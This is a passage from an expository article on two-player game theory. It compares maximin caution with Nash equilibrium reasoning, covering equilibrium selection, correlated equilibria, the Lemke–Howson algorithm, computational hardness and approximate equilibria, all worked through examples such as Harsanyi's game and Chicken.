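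|---|---|---|---|
| Row's maximin | 1/4 | 3/2 | 13/4 |
| Row's minimax | 4/5 | 2/5 | 8/5 |
| Column's maximin | 2/5 | 8/5 | 8/5 |
| Column's minimax | 1/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |

Row can hold Column to 8/5 only by playing x most of the time, which gives Row an expected payoff of 2/5 if Column plays y. If Row protects Row's own payoff instead, Column can get as much as 13/4. Column's two strategies are closer together. The one that protects Column's payoff limits Row's almost as well as the other does, and the one that limits Row's payoff protects Column's almost as well.

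Row does not face this choice in a constant-sum game. If we replace Column's payoffs with 3 minus Row's, the cells become (3, 0), (0, 3), (1, 2) and (2, 1). Column now expects 2 − 2p from x and 1 + 2p from y. Row minimizes the larger of these by setting them equal, at p = 1/4, which is also Row's maximin strategy. The two strategies coincide because every amount that Row takes away from Column goes to Row, so limiting Column's payoff is the same problem as guaranteeing Row's own.

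When the total payoff varies, a player has to choose between maximizing their own payoff and minimizing the opponent's. Fox lists these as separate objectives and gives the example of a large corporation that temporarily gives up profit to bankrupt a start-up. The corporation might profit later if the start-up closes or agrees to terms. But in a game played once, lowering the opponent's payoff has no value in itself, so it is useful mainly as a punishment when the players meet repeatedly.

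### What maximin has going for it

Row can find the maximin strategy without knowing Column's payoffs. If Column's payoff in the bottom-left cell rose from 4 to 400, Row would still play x a quarter of the time. Hargreaves Heap and Seven consider this one of maximin's attractions, since players usually know their own aims better than their opponent's. To find the minimax strategy, a player needs to know the opponent's payoffs but not their own.

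Maximin strategies are interchangeable. A player may have several, but each guarantees the security level whatever the opponent does, so the two players don't have to agree beforehand on which ones to use. Maximin strategies are also easy to compute with a linear program, whereas nobody knows an algorithm that finds an equilibrium quickly in every large two-player game.

Players can also use maximin with much less information about payoffs. If Row knows only their own ranking of the cells and can't randomise, Row can still choose y, the action with the better worst outcome. By the same reasoning, Column plays x, and they end up at (1, 4).

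Tennenholtz focuses on a different advantage of the guarantee, that it doesn't rely on the other player being rational. The motivating case is a program that shares a network with other people's programs, some of which may be faulty. Suppose two programs each send a message over one of two lines. A message is worth 6 on the fast line and 4 on the slow one, and half as much if both programs choose the same line. A program that picks the fast line with probability 2/5 expects 2/5 × 3 + 3/5 × 4 = 3.6 if the other program picks the fast line, and 2/5 × 6 + 3/5 × 2 = 3.6 if the other picks the slow one. The designer can count on an average of 3.6 even if the other program is faulty and sends everything down one line.

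### Would the opponent really do that?

To guarantee a minimum payoff, a player may give up a higher one by guarding against something the opponent isn't going to do. In a passage quoted in *One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2019), von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledge that such a player is preparing for an opponent guided by "the desire to inflict a loss rather than to achieve a gain". The two desires are identical in a zero-sum game, but they can conflict in other games.

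Suppose Row is a firm deciding whether to enter a market, and Column is the firm already there. Column can share the market peacefully or start a price war:

| | Column keeps the peace | Column starts a price war |
|---|---|---|
| **Row enters** | 5, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Row stays out** | 2, 6 | 2, 4 |

Entering could leave Row with 0, while staying out guarantees 2. Mixing doesn't help, because any chance of entering lowers Row's expected payoff in a price war. Row's maximin strategy is therefore to stay out. But a price war lowers Column's payoff by 2 whatever Row does, so keeping the peace is Column's dominant strategy, and a Column that cares about its own payoffs will never start a price war. Against such a Column, Row would get 5 by entering but gets only 2 by playing maximin.

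Ismail makes the same objection with a similar game, in which the opponent would have to hurt himself to do the damage. Maximin can't take this into account, because it ignores the opponent's payoffs. Ignoring them makes maximin easy to use, but wasteful here.

If the table is right, Column's payoffs already include any spite, so spite is no reason to play maximin. A better reason is that the table may be wrong. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, notes that an opponent who looks irrational may have a different model of the game, perhaps with a different estimate of what a successful attack is worth. Opponents also make mistakes.

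How much this matters depends on how likely the feared action is. If Column starts a price war with probability r, Row expects 5(1 − r) from entering, so staying out is better only if r is above 3/5, which would take a lot of spite or error. In Chicken, a much smaller risk can justify playing safe. Ganzfried uses a version in which a driver gets 0 if both swerve, −1 for swerving alone, 1 for going straight alone and −10 in a crash. Swerving is the maximin strategy, and it is also the best response if the other driver goes straight more than one time in ten, because a crash is so much worse than giving way.

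Ganzfried turns this reasoning into a general method. The player assigns a probability to the opponent being hostile, meaning that the opponent minimises the player's payoff, and assumes that the opponent otherwise plays a best response. In one example, a guard can defend one of three targets, and under this method the guard plays the maximin strategy only when the probability of hostile play is at least about 57%. The method does not help a player who has no idea what that probability is. Still, asking how likely hostile play is seems better than asking whether to be cautious at all.

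An opponent may also be willing to harm a player only if its own payoff stays above some threshold. *A maximin based, linear programming approach to worst-case scenario control* (2024) considers such opponents, against whom a player can do better than the maximin payoff. Suppose that Column in the market game wants to hurt Row but insists on an expected payoff of at least 2. If Row always enters, Column gets 3 from peace and 1 from a price war, so it can choose a price war at most half the time. Row then expects at least 5/2 from entering, more than the 2 from staying out.

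Ismail goes further and proposes that players ignore harmful moves that don't profit the opponent. Each player would judge a possible agreement by the worst that could happen if the other either kept to it or broke it for gain. In one of Ismail's games, each player has three actions and any of them can lead to a payoff of 0, so maximin among pure strategies can't rank them. One pair of actions gives both players 100. Column could get 105 by switching actions, but Row would still get 100. Column could also reduce Row to 0, but only by accepting 0 too. If we rule out that move, each player can count on 100 from the agreement. But Row must now know Column's payoffs and trust Column to act on them.

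### Playing to beat the opponent

Some players care more about outscoring their opponent than about getting a high payoff. Subtracting the opponent's payoff from one's own makes any game zero-sum, so maximin and minimax coincide again for these players.

In Harsanyi's game, Row's payoff minus Column's is 2 or −2 in the top row and −3 or 2 in the bottom row. Row's maximin strategy for these differences is to play x with probability 5/9, and Column's is to play x with probability 4/9. Row then expects to finish 2/9 behind Column. In the original payoffs, this strategy guarantees Row only 8/9, when Row could have guaranteed 3/2.

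The subtraction also removes the players' shared preference for (1, 4) over (0, 2). Row now prefers (0, 2), since losing by 2 is better than losing by 3. Because the rule changes what a player wants, Hargreaves Heap and Seven exclude it from their study of how cautious rules serve a player's existing aims.

The strategy that maximises the guaranteed difference also depends on the arbitrary units of the payoffs. If we multiply Row's payoffs by 10, the probability with which Row plays x under this strategy falls from 5/9 to 14/45, while under the ordinary maximin strategy it stays at 1/4.

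Chicken shows how much harm players can do by caring only about the difference between their payoffs. Suppose that when one driver swerves and the other drives on, the one who swerves gets 1 and the other gets 4. If your opponent swerves, driving on puts you 3 ahead, while swerving leaves you level. If your opponent drives on, driving on keeps you level, while swerving puts you 3 behind. Driving on therefore dominates, and two drivers with this aim will crash. They finish level, but each gets the worst payoff in the table.

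In some settings, the difference between the players' payoffs is the right thing to measure. In a contest with one prize, only finishing ahead counts, and the payoffs should reflect that from the start. Relative payoffs can also matter when strategies evolve in a small population, because a strategy that hurts its user can still spread if it hurts the others more. *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) recounts Mark Schaffer's observation from the late 1980s that, in symmetric games, a strategy is evolutionarily stable in a finite population exactly when it forms a symmetric pure equilibrium of the game with payoffs replaced by differences. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) adds that different symmetric games can have the same table of differences, so a player who looks only at that table can't tell whether both sides stand to gain a great deal or lose everything.

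## What does equilibrium reasoning recommend?

Unlike maximin, equilibrium reasoning uses the opponent's payoffs as well as the player's own. The player assumes that each side will choose whatever is best for it given the other's strategy, and looks for pairs of strategies that fit this assumption.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can get a higher expected payoff by changing strategy alone. With the matrices A and B from before, the pair p\*, q\* is an equilibrium if

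- p\*·Aq\* ≥ p·Aq\* for every strategy p that Row could use, and
- p\*·Bq\* ≥ p\*·Bq for every strategy q that Column could use.

In the market-entry game, where maximin kept Row out, the only equilibrium is for Row to enter and Column to keep the peace.

### Nash's existence theorem

No cell of Harsanyi's game is an equilibrium, because in every cell one player would do better with the other action. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and Nash proved that every finite game has at least one. His 1951 proof relies on a rule for adjusting strategies:

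1. Take any pair of mixed strategies. For each action, calculate how much more it would bring than the player's current strategy does. If it would bring less, count its advantage as zero.
2. Add each action's advantage to its probability. Then divide by the new total, so that the player's probabilities again add up to 1.

Suppose Row plays x half the time and Column plays x a quarter of the time. Row's expected payoff is currently 5/4 but would be 7/4 from y, so y has an advantage of 1/2 and x has none. The rule lowers Row's probability of x from 1/2 to 1/3. For Column, x has an advantage of 9/8, so the rule raises Column's probability of x from 1/4 to 11/17.

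The rule is continuous, meaning that a small change in the old strategies makes only a small change in the new ones. In a two-by-two game, a pair of mixed strategies is a point in a square, with Row's probability of x on one axis and Column's on the other. The rule maps each point in the square to a point in the same square. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a continuous rule leaves at least one point where it is. The theorem also covers the higher-dimensional shapes needed when players have more actions.

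Nash then showed that a fixed point is an equilibrium. A strategy's payoff is an average over the actions it uses, so the worst of those actions can't have a higher payoff than the strategy as a whole, and its advantage is zero. If any other action had a positive advantage, dividing by the total would reduce the worst action's probability, and the point would move. So at a fixed point no action has a positive advantage, and neither player can gain by switching.

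Nash's shorter proof, from 1950, used Shizuo Kakutani's theorem about rules that send each point to a set of points, such as the set of best responses. Neither theorem gives a practical way to find the equilibrium.

### The indifference condition

In Harsanyi's game, both players must mix in equilibrium because their best responses form a cycle. If either player always chose the same action, the other would choose the best response to it, and the first would then gain by switching.

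A mixed strategy is a best response only if every action it uses is one too. Row will therefore mix only if x and y are worth the same to Row, and the same holds for Column. This is the indifference condition, and it gives one equation for each player:

- Row is indifferent if 3q = 2 − q, so Column plays x with probability q = 1/2.
- Column is indifferent if 4 − 3p = 2p, so Row plays x with probability p = 4/5.

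Row's expected payoff is 3/2 and Column's is 8/5, which are also their security levels. The cells (3, 1) and (0, 2) each occur with probability 2/5, and (1, 4) and (2, 0) each with probability 1/10. Both players prefer (1, 4) to (0, 2), but (0, 2) occurs four times as often.

Row's probability of playing x comes from an equation that contains only Column's payoffs. If Row played x more than four times in five, Column would always play y, and Row would then want to play y. If Row played x less often than that, Column would always play x, and Row would then want to play x. Column is willing to mix only when Row plays x exactly four times in five, and Row is willing to mix only when Column plays x and y equally often.

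This is strange advice to give Row. If Column plays x half the time, Row gets 3/2 from any strategy, so Row has no reason to choose 4/5. If Column plays x more or less often, Row should always play the same action. Aumann (1987) observed in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* that players in equilibrium need to randomise only to keep the others from deviating.

The advice makes more sense as a description of a population, in which no individual has to care about the exact proportion of people playing x. If more than four-fifths of the people in Row's position play x, those in Column's position do better with y, which makes y the better action for Row.

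Harsanyi offered another explanation in 1973. Suppose that each player's payoffs vary slightly from one occasion to the next, for reasons that the opponent can't observe. Row might play x except when its payoff from x is unusually low, which happens one time in five. Row then has a reason for each choice and never chooses at random, but Column still faces a four-in-five chance that Row will play x.

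### Where equilibrium is clear and still disappointing

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both suspects to confess, because silence is a dominated strategy and, as Nash noted, no equilibrium can involve one. With the payoffs from the earlier table, mutual silence would give each suspect 3 instead of 1, but it is not an equilibrium because a suspect who expects the other to stay silent can get 4 by confessing.

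At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Another cell may still be better for both, but reaching it would require them to change together.

### More than one equilibrium

Chicken has three equilibria:

| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row drives on** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In two of the game's three equilibria, one driver swerves and the other drives on. The driver who swerves gets 1 and would get 0 by driving on, while the other gets 4 and would get 3 by swerving, so neither gains by switching. In the third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. If the opponent swerves with probability s, swerving has an expected payoff of 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s, and driving on has an expected payoff of 4s. These are equal at s = 1/2, so each driver swerves half the time. Each has an expected payoff of 2, and they crash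 one time in four.

In Chicken, each driver gets 4, 1 or 2, depending on the equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria pay a player the same amount. The equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, so if the players aim for different equilibria, the strategies they choose still form an equilibrium. In Chicken, each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves. If both act on that preference, they both drive on and get 0, although each could have guaranteed 1 by swerving.

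Equilibrium reasoning can leave a player worse off than caution would, even when both players reason the same way and choose equilibrium strategies. Nash called a game solvable only if its equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, and Chicken is not solvable in this sense.

This problem can arise even when the players' interests coincide. In one of Nash's examples, two players each get 1 if they choose matching actions and each lose 10 if they don't. Both matching outcomes are equilibria and the players like them equally, so they can't use the payoffs to choose between them. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player chooses each action half the time and has an expected payoff of −4.5.

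Another of his examples has an equilibrium that hardly anyone would recommend. Each player gets 1 if both choose their first action, and 0 otherwise. Both choosing their second action is also an equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching alone. But the second action never does better than the first, and a player who thinks the other might choose the first action should choose it too.

### Harsanyi and Selten's selection theory

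In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to pick out a single equilibrium in every finite game. One of their criteria is risk. We can see how it works in a third example from Nash's paper:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **Bottom** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Both top-left and bottom-right are equilibria. Row prefers bottom-right and Column prefers top-left. To find which is risk-dominant, we calculate how much each player would lose by switching while the other stays, and multiply the two losses. At top-left, Row would lose 5 and Column 6, so the product is 30. At bottom-right, Row would lose 3 and Column 2, so the product is 6. Top-left is risk-dominant because its product is larger.

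Top-left is the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do, because aiming for it risks a payoff of −1, while aiming for bottom-right risks −4. Nash remarked in 1951 that empirical tests showed a tendency toward top-left, long before any theory of equilibrium selection predicted it.

Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to another criterion, payoff dominance, which favours an equilibrium that is better for both players. The two criteria can conflict. Suppose two players each get 4 if both attempt a joint project, a player who stays out gets 3 either way, and a player who attempts it alone gets 0. Staying out is risk-dominant, since the product of the losses is 9 for that equilibrium and 1 for the joint project. The 1988 theory still selects the joint project. Harsanyi later changed his mind, and his 1995 theory relied on risk alone.

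In Chicken, neither criterion distinguishes between the two equilibria in which one driver swerves, because the drivers' positions are identical. A theory that treats identical players alike can't favour either driver, so it selects the mixed equilibrium. This answer is definite, but it leads to a crash a quarter of the time. Players can also coordinate through a selection theory only if they know that they are both using it.

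### Correlated equilibrium

The drivers could instead use a shared signal, such as a public coin toss, to decide who swerves. Each then expects a payoff of (4 + 1)/2 = 5/2, and neither can gain by ignoring the result. Both do better than in the mixed equilibrium because they never crash.

Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that players can sometimes do better still if each learns only part of the result of a random draw. Forges and Ray (2024) describe his device in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, and it also works in Chicken. The device draws A, B or C with equal probability. Row learns only whether the result is A, and drives on if it is and swerves if it isn't. Column learns only whether the result is C, and likewise drives on if it is and swerves if it isn't.

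| Result | Row | Column | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | drives on | swerves | 4, 1 |
| B | swerves | swerves | 3, 3 |
| C | swerves | drives on | 1, 4 |

If Row learns that the result is A, Row knows that Column will swerve, so driving on brings 4 and swerving only 3. If Row learns that the result is not A, B and C are equally likely. Swerving then brings an expected (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and driving on brings (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so Row gains nothing by disobeying. The same holds for Column. Each driver expects (4 + 3 + 1)/3 = 8/3, which is more than the public coin gives.

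The arrangement works only if neither driver can tell when the result is B. If Row knew it was B, Row would know that Column was about to swerve, and would drive on. The probability of B also can't exceed 1/3. If it did, a driver who is supposed to swerve would be more likely than not to face another who swerves, and would drive on instead.

In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a cell of the table according to known probabilities and privately tells each player which action to take. Neither player can gain by disobeying if the other obeys. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, one in which each player's instruction carries no information about the other's.

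A mediator doesn't help in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a suspect whom the mediator tells to stay silent does better by confessing. In Harsanyi's game, the mediator's best efforts lead back to the Nash equilibrium. Let a and b be the probabilities of the top two cells, (3, 1) and (0, 2), and let c and d be those of the bottom two, (1, 4) and (2, 0). The players obey only if four conditions hold:

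- Row obeys an instruction to play x if 3a ≥ a + 2b, so a ≥ b.
- Row obeys an instruction to play y if c + 2d ≥ 3c, so d ≥ c.
- Column obeys an instruction to play x if a + 4c ≥ 2a, so 4c ≥ a.
- Column obeys an instruction to play y if 2b ≥ b + 4d, so b ≥ 4d.

Together, these inequalities give a ≥ b ≥ 4d ≥ 4c ≥ a. The chain begins and ends with a, so all its terms are equal. The only solution is a = b = 2/5 and c = d = 1/10, which are the probabilities the players produce by mixing independently.

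Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria. The conditions are linear inequalities in the probabilities of the cells, however large the table, so a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray report that a vast majority of subjects in laboratory experiments follow a mediator's recommendations, although it is hard to tell why.

### What the players must know

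The definition of equilibrium doesn't explain why anyone would play an equilibrium strategy. It implies only that Row should play one if Column will, and that Column should if Row will. Aumann wrote that many people find this argument circular, "consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling."

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what knowledge would be enough for two players' choices to form a Nash equilibrium. In the simplest case, both players are rational, meaning that they maximise their expected payoff given their beliefs, and each knows what the other will do. Their choices are then best responses to each other by definition. But opponents rarely know each other's choices in advance.

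Their main result for two players assumes that the players know each other's beliefs rather than each other's choices. If each player knows both players' payoffs, knows that the opponent is rational, and knows the probabilities the opponent assigns to the player's actions, then the two sets of beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. On this view, the 4/5 in Harsanyi's game describes Column's uncertainty about what Row will do, and Row picks an action without randomizing.

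The proof starts with any action that Column thinks Row might choose. Column knows Row's payoffs and beliefs, and knows that Row is rational, so the action must be a best response to what Row believes about Column. The same argument applies to every action that Row thinks Column might choose. Each player's belief about the other therefore gives positive probability only to best responses, as the indifference condition requires.

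This rules out other beliefs. Suppose, for example, that Column thinks Row is equally likely to play x or y, and Row knows this. Column's expected payoff is then 5/2 from x and 1 from y, so Row can be sure that Column will play x. Row's best response to x is x. Column knows what Row believes, and so knows that Row will play x, which contradicts Column's belief that Row is equally likely to play x or y.

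Game theorists had often written that equilibrium requires common knowledge, in which everybody knows something, knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. Aumann and Brandenburger admitted they had written this too, but their theorem for two players requires only the first level, in which everybody knows it. With three or more players, the theorem requires more, including common knowledge of what everyone believes, even when any two players agree about a third.

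Requiring Row to know the probabilities Column assigns to Row's choices is still demanding. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what the salesman expects. An army would find it much harder to learn what its enemy expects. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so players can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

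If the players don't know each other's beliefs, rationality alone leads to a weaker conclusion. Aumann assumed common knowledge that both players are rational, and that they would assign the same probabilities to everything if they had the same information. The probabilities an outside observer would assign to their choices then form a correlated equilibrium, which need not be a Nash equilibrium.

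Even this depends on the players agreeing about probabilities. Aumann describes a zero-sum game in which each player has two actions that lead to winning or losing 9, and a third, cautious action. If each player believes they have a two-thirds chance of winning, both expect 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 9 = 3, although their payoffs must add up to zero. Each is acting rationally given their own beliefs, but at least one player's beliefs are wrong.

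### Finding an equilibrium by trying supports

To find the equilibria of a small table, we can go through the possible supports. A strategy's support is the set of actions it uses. For each pair of supports:

1. Write down equations that make all the actions in Row's support equally good for Row, and solve them for Column's probabilities.
2. Do the same for Column's support to find Row's probabilities.
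3. Reject the pair if any probability is negative, or if a player could do better with an action outside their support.

In a two-by-two game, each player has three possible supports, so there are nine pairs to check. In Harsanyi's game, only the pair in which both players use both actions yields an equilibrium, while in Chicken three pairs do. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of actions. With ten actions, each player has 1,023 possible supports, which makes more than a million pairs, and with twenty actions each there are about a trillion pairs.

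### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

Carlton Lemke and J. T. Howson published a more direct method in 1964. It uses the fact that in equilibrium, every action either is a best response or has probability zero. *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2024) describes the usual way to track this. Each action gets a label, and a pair of strategies has that label if the action is unused or is a best response. A pair that has all the labels is an equilibrium.

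The algorithm starts from an artificial position in which neither player plays anything, so that every action is unused and all the labels are present. It then gives up one label and follows a path until that label reappears. In Harsanyi's game, we can start by giving up the label of Row's x:

1. Row starts to play x. Column's best response is y.
2. Column starts to play y. Row's best response is now y.
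3. Row mixes in y and raises its probability until Column's x becomes as good as Column's y. This happens when Row plays y one time in five.
4. Column mixes in x and raises its probability until Row's x becomes as good as Row's y, when Column plays each half the time. The label of Row's x has reappeared, so the path ends.

The path ends at the equilibrium we found from the indifference condition. In larger games, an action's probability may also fall to zero along the way. The algorithm then drops the action and no longer requires it to be a best response.

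The path can't loop. At each stop, exactly one action is both unused and a best response, so there are only two ways to go, back along the path or forward. Returning to an earlier stop would require a third way in. There are finitely many stops, so the path must end, and it can only end where all the labels are present.

This argument assumes that the game is nondegenerate, meaning that no strategy has more pure best responses than the number of actions it uses. Games with ties may violate this, but a tiny change to the payoffs fixes it. In a nondegenerate game, the paths link the equilibria and the artificial starting position in pairs, so the number of equilibria is odd. Harsanyi's game has one and Chicken has three.

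In Chicken, the algorithm finds one of the two equilibria in which only one driver swerves. The label dropped at the start determines which one, and none of the four labels leads to the mixed equilibrium. Because the choice of label is arbitrary, the result is no reason to favour either driver. An analyst can find all the equilibria of a small game with software such as the program described in *Game Theory Explorer* (2014), which uses path-following for larger games. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) explains both methods.

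### Why large games are hard

The Lemke–Howson algorithm is usually fast, but Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed games in which it takes exponentially many steps. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) compares it to the simplex method for linear programs, which also works well in practice but can take exponential time. Linear programs can also be solved by other algorithms whose running time never grows faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found such an algorithm for computing equilibria.

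There is strong evidence that no fast algorithm exists for finding equilibria in general. It comes from the study of a class of problems called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined largely to capture the difficulty of finding equilibria. A typical problem in the class describes an enormous network of paths. We know where one path starts, and the task is to find an end of some path. Such an end must exist, for the same reason that the Lemke–Howson path must end, but following the path could take far too long.

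A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for every problem in the class. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four players. Other proofs soon extended the result to three players. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) reports that these methods could not handle two-player games. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng settled that case in 2006. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that their proof turns a path problem into a two-player game in which every equilibrium effectively simulates the circuits that describe the paths.

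NP-complete problems, the better-known class of hard problems, are yes-or-no questions. Whether a game has an equilibrium isn't a hard question, because the answer is always yes. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes finding an equilibrium as about as close to NP-complete as a problem can be when a solution always exists.

Finding an equilibrium with a particular property is computationally hard. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium that pays each player at least a given amount, or whether it has more than one equilibrium. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm extended these results in 2003. A selection theory that favours the equilibrium with the best payoffs may therefore be impossible to apply in a large game.

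These results also weaken equilibrium as a prediction. If no computer can find the equilibrium of a large game in a reasonable time, it is hard to see how the players could. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* argues that anyone who cites the existence of equilibria in debates about free markets should also consider how hard they are to find. This objection does not apply to small games like Chicken, whose equilibria are easy to compute.

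### Settling for nearly an equilibrium

A player might be content with a strategy that is almost a best response. Rescale both players' payoffs to run from 0 to 1. An ε-approximate equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain more than ε by switching. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, use a method by Daskalakis, Aranyak Mehta and Papadimitriou to illustrate how such algorithms work:

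1. Pick any action for Row, and find Column's best response to it.
2. Find Row's best response to Column's action.
3. Let Row play each of the two Row actions half the time, while Column keeps to the same action.

Half of Row's strategy is a best response to Column's action, so Row can gain at most half the range of Row's payoffs by switching. Column's action is a best response to the other half of Row's strategy, so Column can likewise gain at most half the range of Column's payoffs. In Harsanyi's game, if we start with Row's x, Column plays y and Row mixes x and y equally. Row could gain 1 by always playing y, which is a third of the range of Row's payoffs. Column could gain 3/2 by playing x, which is three-eighths of the range of Column's payoffs, so these strategies form a 3/8-approximate equilibrium.

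Better algorithms lowered the guarantee from 1/2 to about 0.34 by 2008, where it stayed for about fifteen years. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) lowered it to just over 1/3. In October 2026, Li and Li reached about 0.3095 for all two-player games, with an algorithm and proof they developed using OpenAI's Codex. *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) reached about 0.2929 for games in which both players face the same situation, such as Chicken. Its algorithm solves a series of zero-sum games and uses the solutions to correct a single strategy that both players use.

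Slower algorithms can get as close to equilibrium as we like. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Mehta showed that players can come within any fixed ε of equilibrium with strategies that use few actions. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number available, so a computer can search through all such strategies in roughly n^(log n) steps for a game with n actions per player. That is more than any fixed power of n but much less than an exponential. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that for some small fixed ε, no algorithm can do substantially better, assuming the hardest problems in PPAD take exponential time.

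An error of 0.31 is large enough to allow outcomes that equilibrium reasoning rejects. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 4, a suspect can gain 1, a quarter of the range, by breaking mutual silence. Mutual silence is therefore a 0.25-approximate equilibrium, and so is mutual swerving in Chicken.

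## Which should a player follow when maximin and equilibrium differ?

In Harsanyi's game, maximin and equilibrium reasoning lead to different strategies but to the same expected payoffs, 3/2 for Row and 8/5 for Column. The sections "What can a player guarantee against any opponent?" and "What does equilibrium reasoning recommend?" calculate both. The strategies differ in how much they depend on the opponent:

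| Strategy | Probability of x | Payoff if the opponent plays x | Payoff if the opponent plays y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row's maximin | 1/4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Row's equilibrium | 4/5 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Column's maximin | 2/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Column's equilibrium | 1/2 | 1.5 | 2 |

The maximin strategy gives Row 3/2 whatever Column does. The equilibrium strategy gives Row 3/2 only if Column plays x exactly half the time, and it gives Row 0.4 if Column plays y. Row seems to gain nothing for the risk of playing the equilibrium strategy. Column risks much less, because its equilibrium strategy never gives it less than 1.5, just a tenth below its security level.

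Game theorists call a game unprofitable if its equilibrium gives each player no more than the security level. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (2025), in *Learning in unprofitable games*, describe equilibrium play in such games as "notoriously difficult to justify". The Prisoner's Dilemma is also unprofitable, because mutual confession gives each suspect 1, which is no more than confessing guarantees. But in that game the maximin and equilibrium strategies are the same, to confess.

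### The argument for maximin

Harsanyi discussed the game in 1964. Two years later, according to Ismail's *Maximin equilibrium* (2014), he postulated that rational players should use their maximin strategies in games of this kind. In *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972), Aumann and Michael Maschler admitted that they did not know what to recommend, although the maximin strategies seemed preferable to them. They did not favor caution in general, since their main aim was to cast doubt on minimax strategies in zero-sum games with several moves. By 1985 Aumann was more definite, writing of unprofitable games that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies" (quoted by Hargreaves Heap and Seven).

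The argument for maximin holds even if Row is certain that Column will play the equilibrium strategy, because Row then expects 3/2 from every strategy, including maximin. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove more generally that if an equilibrium gives a player exactly the security level, each of that player's maximin strategies is a best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy. Row therefore loses nothing by playing maximin if Column follows the equilibrium, and is still guaranteed the security level if Column does not.

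### Which games are unprofitable

Manfred Holler identified in 1990 which two-by-two games are unprofitable. Pruzhansky (2011), in *Some interesting properties of maximin strategies*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for unprofitability in larger games whose equilibrium uses every action. With two players, the condition is that each player has a mixed strategy that gives the same expected payoff against every action of the opponent.

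Row's maximin strategy in Harsanyi's game gives Row the same payoff whatever Column does, as the table shows. In equilibrium, Column's mix makes Row indifferent between all of Row's strategies, so the maximin strategy must give Row the equilibrium payoff against that mix, and therefore against everything else too. Row's security level therefore can't be lower than the equilibrium payoff. It can't be higher either, because Row could then do better by switching to maximin.

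Chicken's mixed equilibrium fails the test. A driver is always better off if the other swerves, so no mixture can give a driver the same payoff whether or not the other swerves. Each driver expects 2 in the mixed equilibrium but can guarantee only 1. In Harsanyi's game, by contrast, Row always wants Column to choose the same strategy as Row, and Column always wants Row to choose the other one. The two-by-two games where the dispute arises are the cyclic ones in which what each player wants the other to do changes with their own choice, as it does here.

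Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that an equilibrium gives a player exactly the security level if and only if the opponent's equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy. In Harsanyi's game, Row's equilibrium strategy is to play x four times in five, which is the strategy that holds Column down to 8/5. Row therefore plays as if trying to limit Column's payoff, despite having no wish to do so.

### Why the players might not stay with maximin

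Maximin play is not self-enforcing. If Row plays maximin and Column knows it, Column expects 3.25 from x and 0.5 from y, so Column should play x. Row should then switch to x and earn 3 instead of 3/2. But if Column foresees the switch, Column should play y, and Row gets 0. Each switch gives the other player a reason to switch, and the equilibrium strategies are the only pair from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

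If Row plays maximin and Column abandons maximin for x, Row still gets 1.5, because the guarantee holds against every strategy. Row misses the chance to earn 3, but to take that chance Row has to assume that Column hasn't thought one step further. Row also has little reason to exploit a cautious Column, because Row's best reply to Column's maximin strategy, y, earns only 1.6 instead of 1.5.

If Row can predict Column's choice, Row should choose the single action that does better against it, rather than either mixture. If Row can't predict Column, or suspects that Column is the better predictor, maximin is suitable. The equilibrium mixture is harder to justify, because it guarantees less than maximin and never has a higher expected payoff than the better single action.

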